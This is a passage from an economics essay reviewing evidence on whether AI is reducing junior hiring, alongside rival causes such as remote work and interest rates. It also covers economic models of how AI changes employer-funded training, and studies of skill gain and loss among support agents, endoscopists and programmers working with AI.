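The pattern in Sweden is similar to that in the United States. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records covering every employee in the country. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. It had fallen by 4.9% among 26-to-30-year-olds and risen by 1.3% among people over 50. Most of the change happened from 2024 onwards.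 Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the effect on the youngest group is about 1%, no larger than some of the movements before the release.

In an article about the study, Lodefalk and colleagues add that the fall in hiring explains nearly all of this, since the change in departures was only about a quarter as large. Swedish law protects existing staff with a last-in-first-out rule, so the easiest way for an employer to have fewer juniors is not to recruit them. But American employers, who face no such rule, have also hired fewer juniors.

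Finland and Norway look different. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) applied much the same method to Finnish records and found no effect. The Swedish team reweighted its own data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and the Swedish decline hardly changed, so the contrast seems real. Hernæs and Kostøl's *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (2026) followed all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. It found declines among young software developers, but when it compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the estimate for young workers was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

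People most often cite software development as proof that AI is replacing beginners, and the decline in beginners' jobs there is visible in several countries. The Norwegian result is a reason not to assume that the same is happening to all young people in exposed work.

### What job advertisements add

A popular chart shows American share prices rising by more than 70% since late 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30%, and many people have blamed AI for the gap. Swedish data can help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements and found that the fall began when rates rose, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by a further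 12% relative to others after April 2022. The additional fall after ChatGPT's release was about 6%, which could be due to chance.

Higher interest rates therefore explain the start of the general decline better than AI does. The conclusion is less certain for exposed occupations, because more of their decline comes after ChatGPT's release if one uses the Eloundou ratings instead of the Swedish team's own exposure index.

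Job advertisements do not clearly show that employers now prefer experienced people. Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that advertisements for occupations exposed to AI had declined relative to others since ChatGPT, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors (cited in Rost and Stephany's 2026 research survey, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*). Westby and colleagues found that junior software vacancies did fall relative to senior ones, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving. Some of the decline in beginners' jobs may therefore reflect a change in which jobs employers label as junior.

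### The case for remote work

The strongest rival explanation is that firms became less willing to hire juniors when their staff stopped coming to the office. A junior who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, while a senior needs less help. The same occupations are exposed to both changes. Software developers and accountants rank high for both AI and remote work, and electricians and janitors rank low for both. Across 683 occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

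In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analyzed 243 million records of new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires began falling in late 2022 and reached roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Senior hiring rose above its earlier average over the same period.

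The researchers first tested each explanation alone. The junior share fell 1.34 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and 1.69 points more in those where remote work was one standard deviation more common. They then put both into the same calculation to see whether AI exposure still predicted a decline among occupations with equally common remote work. The remote-work effect fell slightly, to 1.42 points, while the AI effect dropped to 0.41. A version that followed individual firms gave almost the same result. When the researchers looked at the share of advertisements open to people with three years' experience or less, AI exposure no longer predicted a decline.

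Among employers with similar exposure to AI and remote work, those that actually offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hiring by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than those that didn't.

This evidence is good, but remote work is measured better than AI exposure. The remote-work measure records how often employers offered remote jobs in each occupation, while the AI measure, the Eloundou ratings, only estimates what a model could do. If both changes mattered equally, the better-measured one would tend to appear to explain most of the effect. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and concluded that the AI ratings would have to contain an implausible amount of random error to produce their result. But the errors may not be random. The payroll study suggests that AI reduces junior employment where people use it to automate and not where they use it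 for help, and a general exposure rating mixes the two. Lambert and Schindler got similar results with other AI measures, including one Anthropic built from actual use, so this objection weakens their finding but does not refute it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have replied with their own data. Adjusting for remote work had a small effect, as the table above shows, and exposed young workers fared worse even in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank telling and reception work. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires in the payroll records after they accounted for remote work.

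The two teams disagree largely because they use different data. One identifies juniors by age, from the payroll records of firms that tend to be large. The other uses an algorithm to infer seniority from job titles and work histories on résumés that people chose to post. Swedish data give some support to the payroll study, since the extra fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT occurred only in occupations that people can't do remotely, where it was about 21%. But Lambert and Schindler, in the September edition of their paper, cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019, much of which came before generative AI was in wide use.

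Lambert and Schindler say their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on employment. They measured firms' actual remote work but not their actual AI use. Hosseini and Lichtinger did measure AI adoption, but firms that took up remote work early were also more likely to adopt AI, so some of the 9% fall at the adopting firms could be due to remote work.

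### What managers say they would do

An experiment avoids this problem because it assigns treatments at random. Between June and August 2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra long-term capacity for work that beginners usually do. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. The others read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

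For standardised work the average answer was 3.2, slightly in favour of AI. For complex work it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. Both jobs were for beginners, so the managers were responding to the tasks rather than to inexperience. An accounting firm that gave its juniors more client work and less invoice entry might have more reason to keep hiring them. But the effect is moderate, since even for complex work the average manager was closer to undecided than to ruling AI out.

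Most of the managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but far more expected decreases than increases. This was true for beginners (31% against 6%) and also for experienced staff (25% against 10%), who have escaped the decline so far. These answers contradicted the researchers' prediction that managers would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI.

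These are answers about an imaginary vacancy and guesses about the future, not hiring decisions. They also vary with how well a firm is doing. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to fall further, 42% predicted that AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue showed no steady trend. Struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, but some may also attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

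### How much of the decline is due to AI?

There is good evidence that American firms are hiring fewer beginners relative to experienced staff in white-collar occupations exposed to AI than they did before 2023, and Swedish firms appear to be doing the same. AI is unlikely to have started the change, because interest rates were already rising, the pandemic hiring boom was ending and remote work had become permanent before AI could do much of a junior's job. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of adjustments in an earlier version of the payroll study, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

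AI has probably contributed since then. The Swedish decline accelerated in the same year. The other explanations also don't explain some of the details well, especially the disappearance of AI-exposed tasks from junior advertisements and the contrast between occupations where people use AI to automate work and those where they use it for help. But the findings from Finland, Norway and the Danish workplaces are evidence against an AI effect, and no study has measured AI's share of the decline. The fall from 18 points to 9 after adjusting for education doesn't measure it, because nobody knows how much of the education effect is itself due to AI.

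A single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap for years, so the gap's continued growth is weaker evidence of AI's role than it looks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard that growth as a reason to suspect AI, because interest rates peaked long ago. But an industry that hires 25 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all until they turn 26 always has 100 young workers. If it cuts its yearly intake to 20 in 2023 and keeps it there, it will have 95 young workers at the end of that year, then 90, then 85, and 80 at the end of 2026.

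A single shock in 2023, whether from remote work, interest rates or exaggerated hopes for AI, could therefore still be widening the gap between junior and senior jobs in 2026, but not for much longer. If the gap is still growing in 2028, something must still be pushing hiring down. Remote work would be an unlikely cause, since most of the shift to it took place in 2020 and 2021.

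## How AI changes the bargain that pays for training

Economists worry that firms acting in their own interest will train too few people, regardless of how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. Beginners can't pay for training in cash, so they do routine work for less than it is worth and receive training in return, an exchange called the *training bargain*. AI lowers the value of that work, and employers can't make up the difference later because trained staff can take their general skills to a rival. If all of this is true, firms will refuse to provide some training that is worth more than it costs.

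### Who pays for general skills

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) explains who pays when an employer teaches skills that are useful elsewhere. In a competitive labour market, the employer won't cover the cost, because it must pay trained workers as much as its rivals would and so gets nothing back. The workers gain from the training, so they have a reason to pay for it by accepting a lower wage while they learn.

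Suppose a trainee's routine work is worth $60,000 a year to an accounting firm, and the seniors who teach the trainee lose $15,000 worth of work. The firm can pay the trainee up to $45,000 without losing money. If the trainee could earn $50,000 in a job that teaches nothing, then at a salary of $45,000 they are paying $5,000 a year for their training.

Now suppose AI can do much of the same work for almost nothing, so the trainee adds only $30,000. The firm can then pay at most $15,000, and the price of the training rises to $35,000 a year. If the trainee adds only $10,000, the trainee would have to pay the firm $5,000 for it to break even.

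In Becker's theory, firms will keep training people even if every trained worker leaves, as long as the trainees can pay for it. Someone who expects to earn far more for thirty years might accept a very low wage, or even pay a fee, if they could borrow the money. But a bank has little reason to lend it, because it can't repossess an accountant's judgement as it could a house. Minimum wage laws also keep pay well above zero, which limits how much trainees can contribute by accepting lower wages.

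Students borrow large sums for university, often with government backing, so the obstacle can sometimes be overcome. But a lender can check that a student enrolled and graduated much more easily than it can check that a senior accountant taught a junior anything.

Routine work has paid for a lot of training. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. That income covers the lawyer's salary and the cost of training. If software reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income but still has to train the lawyer.

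AI can also make the teaching more expensive. Juniors learn by doing tasks that the software could finish faster, so the firm loses some output for each hour they practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose staff must take over when AI fails. In the model, workers need more deliberate practice as AI becomes more reliable, because they take over less often.

A wage floor could explain why the American payroll records show that young people's employment fell while their base pay hardly changed, since employers who can't cut junior pay will cut junior jobs. But a hiring freeze for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

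### Why employers sometimes pay anyway

Many employers pay for general training, though they never would if Becker's assumptions held exactly. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explained this by dropping the assumption of a perfectly competitive labour market. If changing jobs is slow, or other employers can't tell how good someone's training was, the training raises that worker's output by more than their pay.

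Suppose training raises an accountant's output by $30,000 a year but their pay by only $20,000. The firm keeps the other $10,000 a year, so it recovers $40,000 if the accountant stays for four years after qualifying. The accountant's skills are general because other firms could use them, but in practice they are partly firm-specific because the accountant can't get their full value elsewhere.

A firm gains from training its workers only if the gap between their output and their pay grows with skill. A firm that underpays everyone by $5,000, trained or not, gains nothing by training them. Acemoglu and Pischke call a wage structure "compressed" when the gap grows with skill. In a later survey, *Beyond Becker*, they discuss a variety of evidence that supports this kind of theory. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, a 2002 working paper, shows that an employer can also have more reason to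 invest in general skills if it can teach skills useful only to itself.

Employers can therefore sometimes recover the cost of general skills. But the accountant's employer considers only the $10,000 a year that it gains itself, and if the accountant leaves after four years, the next employer may get that gain instead. The amount recovered may also be too small to make up for the lost routine work. If AI cuts the value of a trainee's work from $60,000 to $30,000 a year and the firm still pays $45,000, the firm gets $30,000 less work each year for the same pay. Over three years of training it loses $90,000 of work, more than twice the $40,000 it recovers over the next four years.

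An employer might instead bind trainees by contract. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), based on an interview with the economist Luis Rayo, suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. Such contracts work well where a court can tell whether both sides kept their word. For example, the accounting firm could pay for a trainee's professional exams and require repayment if the trainee leaves within two years.

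Contracts work less well for tacit knowledge. Nobody can prove that a senior colleague passed on a sense for suspicious stock figures, so a trainee who has signed away several years of pay has little protection against a firm that teaches almost nothing.

### Why employers release knowledge slowly

Even without a contract or a compressed wage structure, an employer can keep a trainee by not teaching everything at once. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, studied an expert who trains a novice. The novice has no money and can leave at any time and use whatever they have learned. They stay only because there is more to learn, so they would leave on the second day if the expert taught them everything on the first. The expert still has to teach them something, because otherwise they would produce nothing.

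Suppose a fully trained accountant produces 10 units of value a year forever, and the interest rate is 10%, compounded continuously. Full training is worth 100. A trainee who can already produce 5 a year could leave with knowledge worth 50. They will stay, even unpaid, if they will finish within about seven years, because 100 in seven years is worth about 50 today. With six years left, the promise of full training is worth about 55, so the firm can teach the trainee enough to produce 5.5 a year without losing them. The value of the trainee's knowledge can grow at the interest rate until they are fully trained, a result that appears in Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), an earlier version of the paper.

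The trainee's output grows just fast enough to offset discounting, so each year of training is worth the same to the employer today. The employer's total is therefore the trainee's starting output multiplied by the number of years. The table shows this total for several starting points.

| Trainee's starting output | Years until fully trained | Value to the employer today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 16.1 | 32.2 |
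| 3.7 | 10.0 | 36.8 |
| 5.0 | 6.9 | 34.7 |
| 8.0 | 2.2 | 17.9 |

A trainee who starts with more knowledge produces more from the beginning but has less left to learn, and so leaves sooner. If *y* is the starting output, *Y* the output after training and *r* the interest rate, the employer's total is (y/r) × ln(Y/y), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is largest when *Y* is *e* (about 2.718) times *y*. The employer therefore does best to teach the trainee enough for free to produce 1/*e*, about 37%, of an expert's output, and to teach the rest in exchange for work.

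The threshold of *e* in the later work on AI comes from this result. It depends on the assumptions that the trainee has no cash and can leave at any time, not on any particular property of AI.

The plan is good for the employer but wasteful. In the model, the expert could teach everything immediately, so the trainee spends ten years producing less than they could. Real trainees are paid and need time to learn, but the model helps explain why some apprenticeships last longer and pay less than the difficulty of the work would justify.

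### When AI does the beginner's work

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added AI to this model. AI can do the simpler work by itself, so a trainee becomes useful only after learning enough to outperform it. Their *expertise leverage ratio* is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. In another version, they divide the value of a graduate working with AI by what AI produces alone, which is nearly the same comparison.

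Suppose an expert produces 10 and a novice who just beats AI produces 2, a ratio of 5. Even without AI, the employer would have started the trainee at 3.7, which is above AI's level, so training still takes ten years and is still worth 36.8 to the employer.

Now suppose AI improves until a novice needs to produce 5 to beat it, while the expert still produces 10, so the ratio is 2. The employer would like to start the trainee at 3.7, but a trainee at that level adds nothing that AI can't do almost for free. The employer must teach the trainee enough to produce 5 before getting any useful work. Training shrinks to 6.9 years, and its value to the employer falls to 34.7.

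This loss is only about 6%, so the ratio falling below *e* does not by itself cause a large change. Whether the firm stops training depends on the cost of recruiting a beginner and getting them started, which *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) also singles out. If that cost is 30, the firm keeps training whether the ratio is 5 or 2. If it is 36, the firm trains when the ratio is 5 and stops when it is 2.

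The economy would lose out if training stopped. A trained accountant would produce 5 a year more than AI alone, which is worth 50 at an interest rate of 10%. The training would cost 36, but no employer would provide it because an employer could collect at most 34.7.

Some of the training places that AI ends are not worth keeping. If AI improves until a novice must produce 8 to beat it, the trained accountant adds only 2 a year, worth 20 in total. Since training has a starting cost of 36, the firm would be right to stop it even if it took everyone's interests into account. If AI could do everything the expert does, the industry would have no reason to train successors, at least for this work.

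#### AI may make experts more valuable

The examples so far hold the expert's output at 10, but AI also helps experts. This is the best objection to the claim that AI must weaken the training bargain. A senior accountant who can check twice as many clients' accounts has more to teach, and trainees will work longer to learn it.

If AI raises an expert's output to 20 and a novice must produce 5 to outperform AI, the ratio is 4. The employer can start the trainee at 7.4 and collect 73.6 over ten years, twice as much as before. Even if the novice must produce 10, which brings the ratio back to 2, the employer collects 69.3. A ratio above *e* guarantees that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is below *e*, a firm would also have to know how much AI had raised its experts' output to tell whether training had become less profitable.

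Rayo described the outcome to Kellogg Insight as a race between the floor, what AI can do alone, and the ceiling, what an expert can do with it. The result may differ between occupations, and between people in the same occupation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) warn that AI could make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable. Firms would then still compete to train a few future stars, but ordinary accountants might find it harder to start their careers.

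Juniors may also be able to offer different work in exchange for training. The German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany were less willing to use AI in place of a beginner when the work required judgement. In the example with a ratio of 2, trainees begin with harder work and produce more from the start. The employer loses only because the trainees finish learning sooner.

The speed of change may be the harder problem. The trainee in the example works for almost seven years in return for knowledge whose value depends on how good AI is when they finish. If they expect AI to do most of an expert's work by then, the promised knowledge is worth little to them, and they may leave early or never apply. Neither the employer nor the trainee can know how good AI will be, so the bargain could fail because people expect AI to do this work, even if it never does.

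### When juniors keep their jobs but learn from weaker experts

An industry can also lose expertise while every junior still has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy where people start as novices and become experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Every project requires an expert and a fixed amount of routine work, some of which machines can do better than novices.

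In the model, the most skilled experts hire all the novices, and the least skilled can't afford to run a project. Because each active expert trains more than one novice, the best experts' methods spread from one generation to the next. This is the model's only source of long-run growth.

In Ide's numerical example, each expert at first needs 1.7 novices. If there are 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts employ all the novices. AI then takes over some of the routine work, so each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and the best 59 employ 71. All 100 novices still have jobs, but the other 29 now learn from the next 24 or so experts, who previously trained no one because they couldn't run a project profitably.

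The table compares total output with and without this automation. Output without it is 100 in the period when the new technology arrives.

| Periods after adoption | Output without the new automation | Output with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 | +68% |
| 1 | 130 | 184 | +41% |
| 2 | 170 | 202 | +19% |
| 3 | 222 | 221 | about 0% |
| 4 | 289 | 242 | −16% |

Output immediately rises by 68% for two reasons. Machines do the newly automated work twice as well as novices, so each team produces 41% more. The extra experts who can now run projects add another 19% to that. But growth falls from 30% per period to less than 10% because the best methods reach fewer people. Judging by the example's discount factor, a period is probably about ten years, so the gain would last roughly three decades.

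Output keeps growing even after the automated economy has fallen behind, so the people living in it would see no decline and could not observe the faster growth they had missed. This makes the problem hard to detect and Ide's theory hard to test.

The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for AI. The model also leaves out that real juniors learn from several colleagues, from books and from their own mistakes, and that some eventually surpass their teachers. In an extension of the model, Ide finds that automating tasks does not harm the transmission of knowledge if those tasks teach novices nothing.

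There is little direct evidence that juniors are moving in this way. Ide cites news reports of American graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no study has yet followed the juniors whom AI displaced. Evidence from other settings suggests that a first job matters. Arellano-Bover (cited by Ide) found in Spanish records that people who happened to start at larger firms earned more for years afterwards, apparently in part because those firms trained them better.

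#### Why the best experts don't keep the places

Novices who work for better experts earn more later. In the model, they accept lower pay to do so, and the better the expert, the lower the pay. But pay can't fall below zero, and the most skilled experts have more novices willing to work for nothing than they have places.

Ide compares this with consulting firms such as McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, which accept about 1% of applicants or fewer. The comparison is only suggestive, since these firms pay well and may reject most applicants because they want people with unusual ability.

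Because of this *zero lower bound* on wages, a top expert deciding whether to automate a task with AI compares only what the machine and a novice would produce. Training with the expert would also raise the novice's income for years, but the novice can't borrow against that income to pay the expert enough for the place. The expert therefore has no reason to count it, and may automate the task even when the novice's loss is larger than the gain in output. The displaced novices then move to weaker experts.

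If novices could borrow to pay for their training, the top experts would keep the novice positions whose training value exceeds the savings from automating them. Because novices can pay only a limited amount, automation can leave the economy worse off overall, but only if people care enough about the future. If they discount it heavily, the early gains in output outweigh the later losses.

#### When AI lets an expert supervise more people

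Ide's basic model assumes that each expert can run only one project, but if AI saves an expert time, they may be able to run several. In the numerical example, the number of novices per project fell from 1.7 to 1.2. If the expert can run at least 42% more projects, they will employ no fewer novices than before, and the best methods will spread at least as fast.

AI can increase the number of trainees an expert takes on only if it makes them easier to supervise, perhaps by catching their simple errors or answering their routine questions, and if it is much more productive than they are. Reducing the time the expert spends on each project isn't enough. Suppose a senior accountant has 40 hours a week and needs two hours to supervise each trainee. Using AI for other work doesn't reduce those two hours, and checking its output takes some of the 40. If the time needed for each task simply adds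 up, the senior will always end up with fewer trainees.

Ide thinks the current evidence fits displacement better, citing the fall in junior employment at American firms that adopted AI. That evidence is disputed, as the Danish results show, and it covers early versions of the technology, so the effect could change as AI improves.

AI could also create new work for juniors. The electronic spreadsheet automated arithmetic that clerks did by hand, but it gave junior analysts new work in cleaning data and checking formulas. In Ide's model, a technology that creates enough valuable new tasks for novices raises output immediately and speeds up growth, because the best experts hire more novices.

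### Does less training mean that the market has failed?

A single firm may be unable to avoid a bad outcome that all firms help to create. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who use their skill and AI to create new tasks for the next workers. If people can learn a great deal on the job, the same technology can lead to two lasting outcomes. In one, firms leave many tasks to people, who become skilled managers and create more tasks. In the other, firms automate most tasks and few people learn.

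Cheaper AI improves the high-learning outcome but can push the low-learning one towards what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, in which people no longer learn on the job at all. Workers are worse off over their lifetimes in the low-learning outcome, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so a firm would see little warning in its accounts. One firm could not change the outcome for the whole economy by training more people, and one trainee could not offer a pay cut large enough to change what the firm automates.

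This is an externality, but training can also fall without one. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) showed in *Immiserizing Automation* that automating junior work can reduce long-run output even if people can borrow freely and labour markets work perfectly. In their model, automation lowers juniors' pay and raises seniors' pay.

Suppose junior pay in accounting falls by $10,000 a year and senior pay fifteen years later rises by the same amount. At an interest rate of 5%, the later $10,000 is worth about $4,800 today. The career becomes less attractive, so some people choose work that needs no experience instead. They would have produced more over their lives as accountants, so output eventually falls.

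The loss of experienced people outweighs the gain in productivity only if automation saves employers little money. Asriyan and colleagues tested the mechanism on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more employment, and their workforces became older. They estimate that robots still raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force cancelled most of the gain in GDP. AI may be cheaper and more capable than those robots, which would make it more likely to raise output in the long run.

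The policy conclusion differs from Ide's. In this model, no policy could prevent the loss of output without hurting someone. Today's seniors, for example, gain from higher pay but never had to accept the lower junior pay, and a policy that protected junior jobs would take that gain away.

Applications for junior jobs could help show which account fits a given industry. If graduates compete for fewer places and would accept lower pay to get one, something is preventing a bargain that both sides want. If graduates stop applying because other careers look better, firms may not be refusing worthwhile training. Both could happen at once, and a fall in the number of junior staff doesn't distinguish between them.

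### Could schools and simulations replace some workplace training?

All these models assume that people gain their expertise at work. If they could gain enough of it elsewhere, firms' reluctance to train them would matter less. Kellogg Insight suggests that universities could teach students enough to be more useful than AI on their first day. Rayo thinks this would mean putting more emphasis on general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output.

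Better schooling has a mixed effect on the employer. In the earlier example, an expert produces 10 and a novice must produce 5 to beat AI. If a graduate arrives able to produce 6, the firm doesn't have to bring them up to AI's level. But the graduate has less to learn from the firm, will stay for about five years instead of seven, and is worth 30.6 to the firm instead of 34.7. The firm is better off only if the schooling saves it at least 4 units of starting costs. The graduate gains either way.

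Schools would also have to keep up with improving AI. A four-year degree that would put a student ahead of today's AI may leave them behind the AI available when they graduate.

Some of what juniors learn at work is hard to reproduce in a classroom. Emanuel and colleagues (cited by Ide) studied office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company. Younger software engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced coworkers, and they later wrote better code. This is good evidence that juniors learn from working near experienced people, though it doesn't show that they couldn't learn the same things outside a workplace.

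Simulations could replace part of that experience. The accounting firm could give trainees the records of old clients, including a few whose frauds came to light years later, and have a senior discuss what they missed. Because the practice doesn't depend on work that a client pays for, it would be just as useful even though AI can do the same work. But the exercise earns nothing, so somebody would have to pay for the senior's time, possibly through training subsidies.

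AI might reduce that cost by teaching novices. Ide suggests that it could give them many examples and answer questions whenever they need help, which would spread tacit knowledge more widely than a few experts can. This would considerably weaken the case for the old training bargain, provided that people who practise with AI also get better at working without it.

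## Whether people still gain expertise when they work with AI

An accountant who has spent six years approving accounts drafted by AI may be unable to prepare similar accounts alone. Job titles and years of service therefore aren't enough to tell whether an industry is keeping its expertise. The quality of the work people do with AI isn't enough either, because it may come from the software.

The number of trainees can overstate or understate the future supply of seniors, because that supply also depends on how long trainees take to qualify. If the accounting firm has 20 juniors who each take six years to qualify, it gains an average of 3.3 seniors a year. If AI helped juniors qualify in three years, the firm could gain four seniors a year with only 12 juniors. But if juniors relied on AI so heavily that they needed ten years to qualify, the firm would gain only two seniors a year from 20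 juniors.

### Support agents who kept their gains during outages

The best evidence that AI speeds up learning comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents working for a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

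Agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average with the AI assistant. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with AI, compared with eight to ten months without it.

The new agents might have been learning faster, or just copying good suggestions. Outages help to tell which, because the software occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours, and agents who had only been copying should then have lost their gains. Agents who had used AI for one month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months finished their chats sooner even without suggestions.

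Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents tried saying things they wouldn't have said themselves, such as summarizing the problem halfway through a conversation, and saw how customers reacted. Their managers' weekly coaching had covered only a few conversations and often amounted to telling them to be quicker.

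The outage results are the weakest part of the study. Outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so agents may have faced different problems during them. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the AI was working, and it is hard to believe that agents were better off without it. The outage data also cover only the length of chats, not whether they solved the problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI shortened support chats and raised customers' ratings at the Chinese company Alibaba, but that just as many customers came back within three days.

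### Doctors who found less without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that used such a system on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

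Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so this is evidence about experts losing performance and doesn't show whether beginners fail to gain expertise.

The main weakness is that other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find less without having lost skill, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But doctors found the same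 number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had become used to the software warning them. A Norwegian trial supports this interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain.

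Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain may not reflect learning, because it disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each procedure. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, performed 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase, which could have raised the group's rate even if no one improved. With so few procedures from some doctors, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

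The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI when researchers measured their performance, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the decline may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, "deskilling" would be the wrong word, although even a temporary decline matters to patients whose adenomas are missed. The Polish result is well known, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill.

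### Learners who let AI do the exercise

The colonoscopy studies did not assign AI at random, but experiments with learners can. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students an ordinary ChatGPT interface for practising mathematics. According to Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), these students' practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in an exam without AI were 17% lower. Other students used an AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice grades also rose, and they did no worse in the exam. The main limitation is the setting, since a pupil practising for an exam may behave differently from an employee who will face the same kind of problem for years.

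Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. All then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

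People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
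| Had AI write code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own methods, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to finish as fast as possible. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior. Yet more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, so the result may apply as much to experienced people learning something new as to beginners.

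### Why AI helped some people learn and not others

The support agents who followed AI most closely learned the most, while the programmers who relied on it most learned the least. One plausible reason is that agents can see what makes a reply good by reading it. They practise it by sending it to a customer, and see within seconds whether it worked. A programmer can paste in working code without learning why it works, and then lacks the understanding to fix it when it breaks.

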